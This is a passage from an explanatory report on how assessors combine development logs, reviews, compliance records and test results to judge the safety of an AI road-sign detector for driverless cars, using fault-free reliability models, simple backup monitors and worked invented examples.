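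The case for a safe harbour depends largely on whether the standard makes products safer. Frontier AI has no detailed technical standard to test, and no outcome data like those researchers have for workplaces. Full immunity would therefore be premature, and a rebuttable presumption like the one in Texas would be a better model. The presumption could cover only the risks the standard addresses and the model version the assessors examined, and a developer that withheld relevant information would lose it. Ohio's rule that the defence depends on the company's actual programme is also worth copying. Under that rule, a company with a certificate from an audit that never took place would still have to prove that it had done the work.

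## Combining the evidence into one judgement

In this invented example, the team with the road-sign detector applies to run its cars on British roads without a driver. It submits the development log, a clean report from outside reviewers, a compliance report for ISO/PAS 8800, and results showing that the detector missed no stop signs in 3,000 approaches. An assessor has to use these four items to decide whether to approve the application, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

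### When to multiply likelihood ratios

The simplest way to combine the items is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Starting from even odds, the justification document in the earlier invented figures (ratio 1.19) and a clean review (3.5) give odds of about 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81 percent. This is correct only if the two items are independent given the claim, meaning that having the document doesn't change the chance of a clean review among either sound or unsound designs.

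Of 100 unsound designs, 80 have the document. If the reviewers study the data and test results for themselves, they pass 16 (20 percent) of those 80. They also pass about 67 (70 percent) of the 95 sound designs that have the document. So 67 of the 83 designs with both the document and the reviewers' approval are sound, which is 81 percent.

If the reviewers read only the document, they will probably miss any fault that the assessor could not see in it. They might then pass half of the 80 unsound designs instead of a fifth. The ratio for their review would fall to 1.4, and the two items together would give a probability of only 62 percent.

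To avoid this mistake, the assessor can take the items one at a time and estimate how many times more likely each is if the design is sound than if it is unsound, given the items already seen. If the compliance report confirms only that a log and a review exist, this ratio is 1, because the assessor has already seen both.

Items of evidence can also depend on each other through a shared assumption. The log, the review and the tests might all rely on the assumption that signs photographed in Germany look like signs on British roads. If there is a 10 percent chance that this is false, no amount of evidence that relies on it can raise confidence much above 90 percent, unless the detector would be safe even if it were false.

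Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, hoping for more confidence than either gives alone. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare this to running two different versions of a program side by side. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse sub-arguments might also help safety cases for frontier AI. The benefit depends on how separate the arguments are, which an assessor can check by listing the assumptions behind each one and looking for any they share.

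### From careful development to a forecast

An 81 percent belief that the design is sound does not predict how often the car will fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, write that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will bring a failure rate below a particular number. Even an exact count of the faults wouldn't give the failure rate, because one fault that affects every journey is worse than twenty that rarely matter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

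Careful development can support a different claim, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. This may well be true of a simple program, and such a program will never fail dangerously, however long people use it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a forecast on this idea:

chance of surviving n uses = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

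Here p is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and q is the chance of a dangerous failure in each use if it has one. The formula assumes that the uses are independent. If q is 0.001, the chances of survival are:

| | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| p = 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

The forecast never falls below p, which is very useful for systems with long lives. To be 90 percent sure that a system will get through 10,000 uses, an assessor who gives no credit for p has to show a failure rate of about one in 100,000 uses, but a p of 90 percent gives the same confidence.

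Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certification works. In their account, the extra objectives for the most critical software make certifiers more confident that it has no faults, and a low expected failure rate follows from that confidence. They had not yet tested the idea, but they proposed doing so by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives are meant to prevent.

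Justifying a value for p is difficult, even for a team whose earlier products never failed. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) found in illustrative calculations that even an excellent record on similar products raises confidence in a new one only modestly, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the old products were or how similar the new one is to them.

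A high p isn't enough by itself either. If there is a 10 percent chance that an aircraft's software has a fault, and the fault would cause a crash on one flight in a hundred, few people would accept the risk. So the assessor also needs evidence about q.

### Failure-free use and gradual release

Failure-free use provides some of that evidence. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.001, then 1,000 uses without a failure raise the probability that the software is fault-free from 90 to 96 percent. The chance of no failure in the next 1,000 uses is then 97.5 percent, compared with 94 percent for the first 1,000.

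Nobody knows q, the chance that faulty software fails on a given use, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the worst forecast. If q were very high, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the fault would hardly matter, so the worst value is somewhere in between. When p, the probability that the software is fault-free, is 0.9 and there have been 1,000 clean uses, the worst value of q is about one in 1,400, and the chance of another 1,000 clean uses is 97 percent. When p is 0.5, the worst-case chance is 83 percent. By comparison, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives only about a 50–50 chance of another n clean hours after n clean hours, if the assessor knows nothing else about the system.

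A developer can use these forecasts to release a system in stages. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its life. Rushby and colleagues point out that certifiers at first need enough confidence only for the first six months with a few aircraft. A clean record from that period then supports a forecast for a larger fleet.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if engineers are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure can support a forecast for about 10n more. On that basis, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support a first year of 100,000 hours. By the worst-case formula, the chance of completing that year without a failure is about 96 percent. Nearly all of that 96 percent comes from the engineers' initial 95 percent confidence, so the method depends heavily on the assurance work done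 before testing.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to gradual release when its only support is testing and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users face a greater risk, but they consider gradual release ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage. Their argument is stronger for passengers, who can wait a year before using a driverless car, than for pedestrians, who can't choose which cars drive past them.

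### Why the forecast fails for a trained detector

For the sign detector, p is close to zero. Its specification allows it to miss 5 percent of frames, and the traffic-cone detector that Herd and Heinemann tested missed about 4 percent of cones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an evaluation that found persistent errors among 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six data sets.

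If the detector is known to miss one sign in 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 approaches without a miss is 37 percent. A detector that does so was lucky, and its chance of getting through the next 1,000 is still 37 percent.

Misses tend to cluster, so the team can't dismiss a 5 percent miss rate by replying that missing a single frame isn't dangerous. If the misses were independent, a detector with that rate would miss a given run of ten frames only about once in ten trillion times. But the detector described earlier that never finds 50 of the 1,000 stop signs also misses 5 percent of frames, and it misses every frame for one sign in 20.

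A car can also fail to respond to something its sensors have detected. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software kept changing its classification of her, so it never established where she was heading. Each trial of the sign detector should therefore be a complete approach to a sign by the whole car, not a single frame.

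### A simple monitor around the detector

The fault-free model can still apply to a simple, conventionally built monitor that checks the detector. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. One channel is complex and presumably has faults, while the other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have none.

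The probability that both channels fail together is at most the failure rate of the complex channel multiplied by the probability that the simple one has a fault. If the detector misses one sign in 1,000 and there is a 10 percent chance that the monitor has a fault, the chance that the car runs a given sign is at most one in 10,000. Fog that defeats one channel may also defeat the other, so multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be a mistake. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that engineers can't assume two channels fail independently.

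The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose the team is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful team's detector misses 0.02 percent of signs, and its monitor has a 2 percent chance of a fault. For a careless team, the figures are 0.18 percent and 18 percent. The averages are 0.1 percent and 10 percent, which multiply to one in 10,000. But multiplying each team's own figures and then averaging the two results gives 1.64 in 10,000, so multiplying the averages understates the risk.

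A monitor for missed stop signs is difficult to build because it has to determine that a sign is there. Automatic emergency braking isn't enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions, the obvious danger when a car misses a stop sign.

A better option would be a conventional program that compares the car's position with a stored map of stop signs and stops the car if the detector misses a sign on the map. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which an ordinary navigation system keeps an unmanned aircraft within a permitted area. The program can't catch a missed sign that was put up since the map was last updated, so the estimate of p has to cover the map and the positioning equipment as well as the code.

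Logs, reviews and compliance are much more useful as evidence for this monitor than for the detector. The monitor is a short program that reviewers can read in full, and standards such as ISO 26262 were written for this kind of software. If the ratios invented earlier applied to the claim that the monitor has no dangerous fault, a log and an independent review would bring p to 81 percent. A separate analysis of the code with a ratio of 2.2 would raise it to 90 percent.

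### What 3,000 clean approaches show

A detector that missed one sign in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The team's clean result therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent, provided the approaches were also representative of the driving the car will do. This is direct evidence and needs no estimate of p. But a miss rate of 0.1 percent is still high for a driverless car, because 1,000 cars that each pass five stop signs a day would together miss about five signs every day.

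If the detector had missed one sign, the team would need about 4,750 approaches in total to support the same limit, and it could not retrain the detector in the meantime.

For systems that must be far more reliable, one failure can reduce an assessor's confidence much more. Salako and Muhammad model a safety monitor that fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. If the analysis distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers, restoring the assessor's confidence takes about 10 trillion more clean decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as if the analysis ignores the type of failure. If the assessor can't rule out that one type of failure was almost impossible to begin with, no number of clean decisions is enough. A developer should therefore record the type of every failure.

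This is hard when a monitor intervenes. If the monitor brakes the car and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, though the result depends on the engineers' simulation.

The team's test report doesn't show that the 3,000 approaches were independent. Suppose that, according to the data log, the team drove past 600 different signs five times each. If the detector always misses the same signs, the five passes by each sign count as one trial, and the limit rises to 0.5 percent.

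The log also shows only 30 approaches in heavy rain, although the car will do 10 percent of its driving in such rain. A detector that missed 10 percent of signs in heavy rain would have about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30. On the road it would miss at least 1 percent of signs overall, ten times the limit the team reported.

The team's verification images can't fix this. Paterson and colleagues expect such images to include more difficult cases than the car will normally meet, which helps to find faults but gives a misleading estimate of how often they will occur in use. The team also needs a random sample of approaches from the driving the car will do. If it has only limited records of that driving, it can follow *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) and give a range for how closely its tests match that driving.

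In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, if there is any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises with the number of clean decisions and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run might mean only that the system stayed in easy conditions.

### How process evidence supports the tests

The log is weak evidence of safety by itself, but here it led the assessor to raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and showed that there were no tests in rain. Logs, reviews and compliance records are most useful when they help an assessor decide whether to believe the test results.

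| What must be true of the tests | Where to find evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The approaches were independent. | The data log, with the place and time of each approach | Count the different signs and days. |
| The conditions match those on the road. | The route plan and the reviewers' comments on it | Compare the shares of rain, darkness and road types with outside records. |
| The team did not tune the detector to the test. | The log of training runs and data sets | Search for test signs in the training data. Ask how many versions took the test. |
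| The team scored the results correctly. | The review of the labels | Label a sample again without seeing the original labels. |
| The car runs the version that the team tested. | The version-control records that the standard requires | Compare fingerprints and repeat some tests on the car's own computer. |

The number of versions matters because each one gives the team another chance to pass by luck. If 20 versions each miss 0.1 percent of signs and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The team could then submit that version with a report showing that it passed, and not mention the others.

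The last row is easy to overlook. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library than the team used in development, and this library stores the detector's weights less precisely. The team therefore has to repeat its verification on the car's hardware. An assessor who compared only the models' names would miss the difference.

*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) treats safety standards as ways to reduce uncertainty about requirements and their implementation, but argues that only testing can validate engineers' understanding of the real world. For the detector, a standard can make the team keep records of its signs and routes, but the team still has to test the detector by driving past the signs.

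### Reaching a decision

An assessor can work through the folder in this order:

1. Write down where and how the developer wants to use the system, and what failure rate would be acceptable there.
2. Look for defects that rule out approval.
3. Work out what failure rate the tests support after allowing for repeated trials and missing conditions.
4. Give credit for a monitor only if there is good evidence that it has no dangerous faults and can prevent the harm in time.
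5. Compare the result with the acceptable rate, and approve, restrict or refuse the use.
6. State which changes or events will end the approval.

Some defects should stop the process at step 2, however good the rest of the folder is:

- The developer trained or tuned the system on the final test data and has no other test.
- Nobody can show that the tested version is the one in the product.
- There is a known way for the system to cause severe harm, and the developer has neither fixed it nor shown that the risk is acceptable.
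- Someone has falsified a record. The same people may have produced the other evidence, so the assessor can no longer trust any of it without checking it independently.
- The developer hasn't defined the intended use, so nobody can tell whether the tests represent it.

The developer can repair most of these, for example by running a new test, and then apply again. A missing item is usually less serious than a defect of this kind, and what it means depends on the item:

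| Missing item | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Development log | The design is more likely to be unsound, and nobody can easily check how the team separated its data. | Ask for the original files. If there are none, commission new tests. |
| Outside review | The team's own blind spots may remain. | Commission a review that starts with the worst hazards and the test data. |
| Compliance evidence | The law may forbid the use. For a conventional monitor, there is also less support for p. | Check the legal position, and reduce or remove the credit for the monitor. |
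| Representative tests | Nobody has a usable estimate of the failure rate. | Refuse unsupervised use. |
| Record of failures in use | Nobody will know if the approval was a mistake. | Require monitoring before release. |

Restricting a system's use makes sense when the evidence is good for some conditions and poor for others. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the system must then reliably detect when it is outside the permitted conditions. For example, a ban on driving in heavy rain is of little use if the car can't measure how hard it is raining.

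For the sign detector, suppose the acceptable rate without a driver is one missed sign in 10,000. The folder has no disqualifying defect, and the team has repeated its tests on the car's computer. The tests on 600 different signs support an upper limit of 0.5 percent on the miss rate outside heavy rain. A map-based monitor that catches 90 percent of missed signs lowers that limit to one in 2,000, which is still five times the acceptable rate. The assessor should therefore refuse driverless use, but could allow the cars on mapped roads, outside heavy rain, with trained safety drivers who have passed realistic tests of their reactions.

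To remove the safety drivers, the team could collect clean approaches to 5,000 different signs in total, which would lower the detector's limit to 0.06 percent. Multiplying that limit by the 10 percent chance of a fault in the monitor, and then by 1.64 to allow for linked doubts, gives just under one in 10,000. Twenty supervised cars that each pass 10 new signs a day could add the remaining 4,400 signs in about three weeks. A cautious assessor would ask for more signs, because the calculation is rough: it treats a 95 percent confidence limit as the true rate and takes the factor of 1.64 from an invented example.

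### What to redo after an update

Approval should cover only the version and conditions that the assessor examined. If either changes, the developer has to work out which evidence still applies.

| Change | What to redo | What may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All tests, with new approaches to support a new limit, and a review of the new data | The evidence for an unchanged monitor |
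| New camera or computer | Tests on the new hardware, including the monitor's response time | Reasons for design choices whose assumptions still hold |
| New region or season | The comparison of test and road conditions, and new approaches there | Some of the old operating record |
| New monitor code or map | The checks on the monitor and the estimate of p | The tests of the detector alone |
| New detection threshold | The counts of missed and phantom signs, on approaches that nobody used to choose the threshold | The recordings and their labels |

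Evidence from past operation can keep some of its value when operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 scenarios completed safely in winter can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

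The example keeps the car's software unchanged, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Giving a retrained detector the same credit would be unwise, because retraining can make it miss signs it used to find. Replaying the old recordings is an easy way to look for such losses. But if the team has used those recordings to improve the detector, it needs data from new approaches to signs to estimate the miss rate.

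Sometimes the hazard analysis also has to change. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had not included this problem, so the developers had to return to the start of the safety process.

A team that retrains its detector every month would need new approaches to thousands of signs each time, which is a good reason to update less often. But delaying the repair of a known fault is dangerous too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. For an urgent repair, the assessor could allow the new version after it passes the old tests, and bring back the safety drivers until the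 team has collected enough new approaches.
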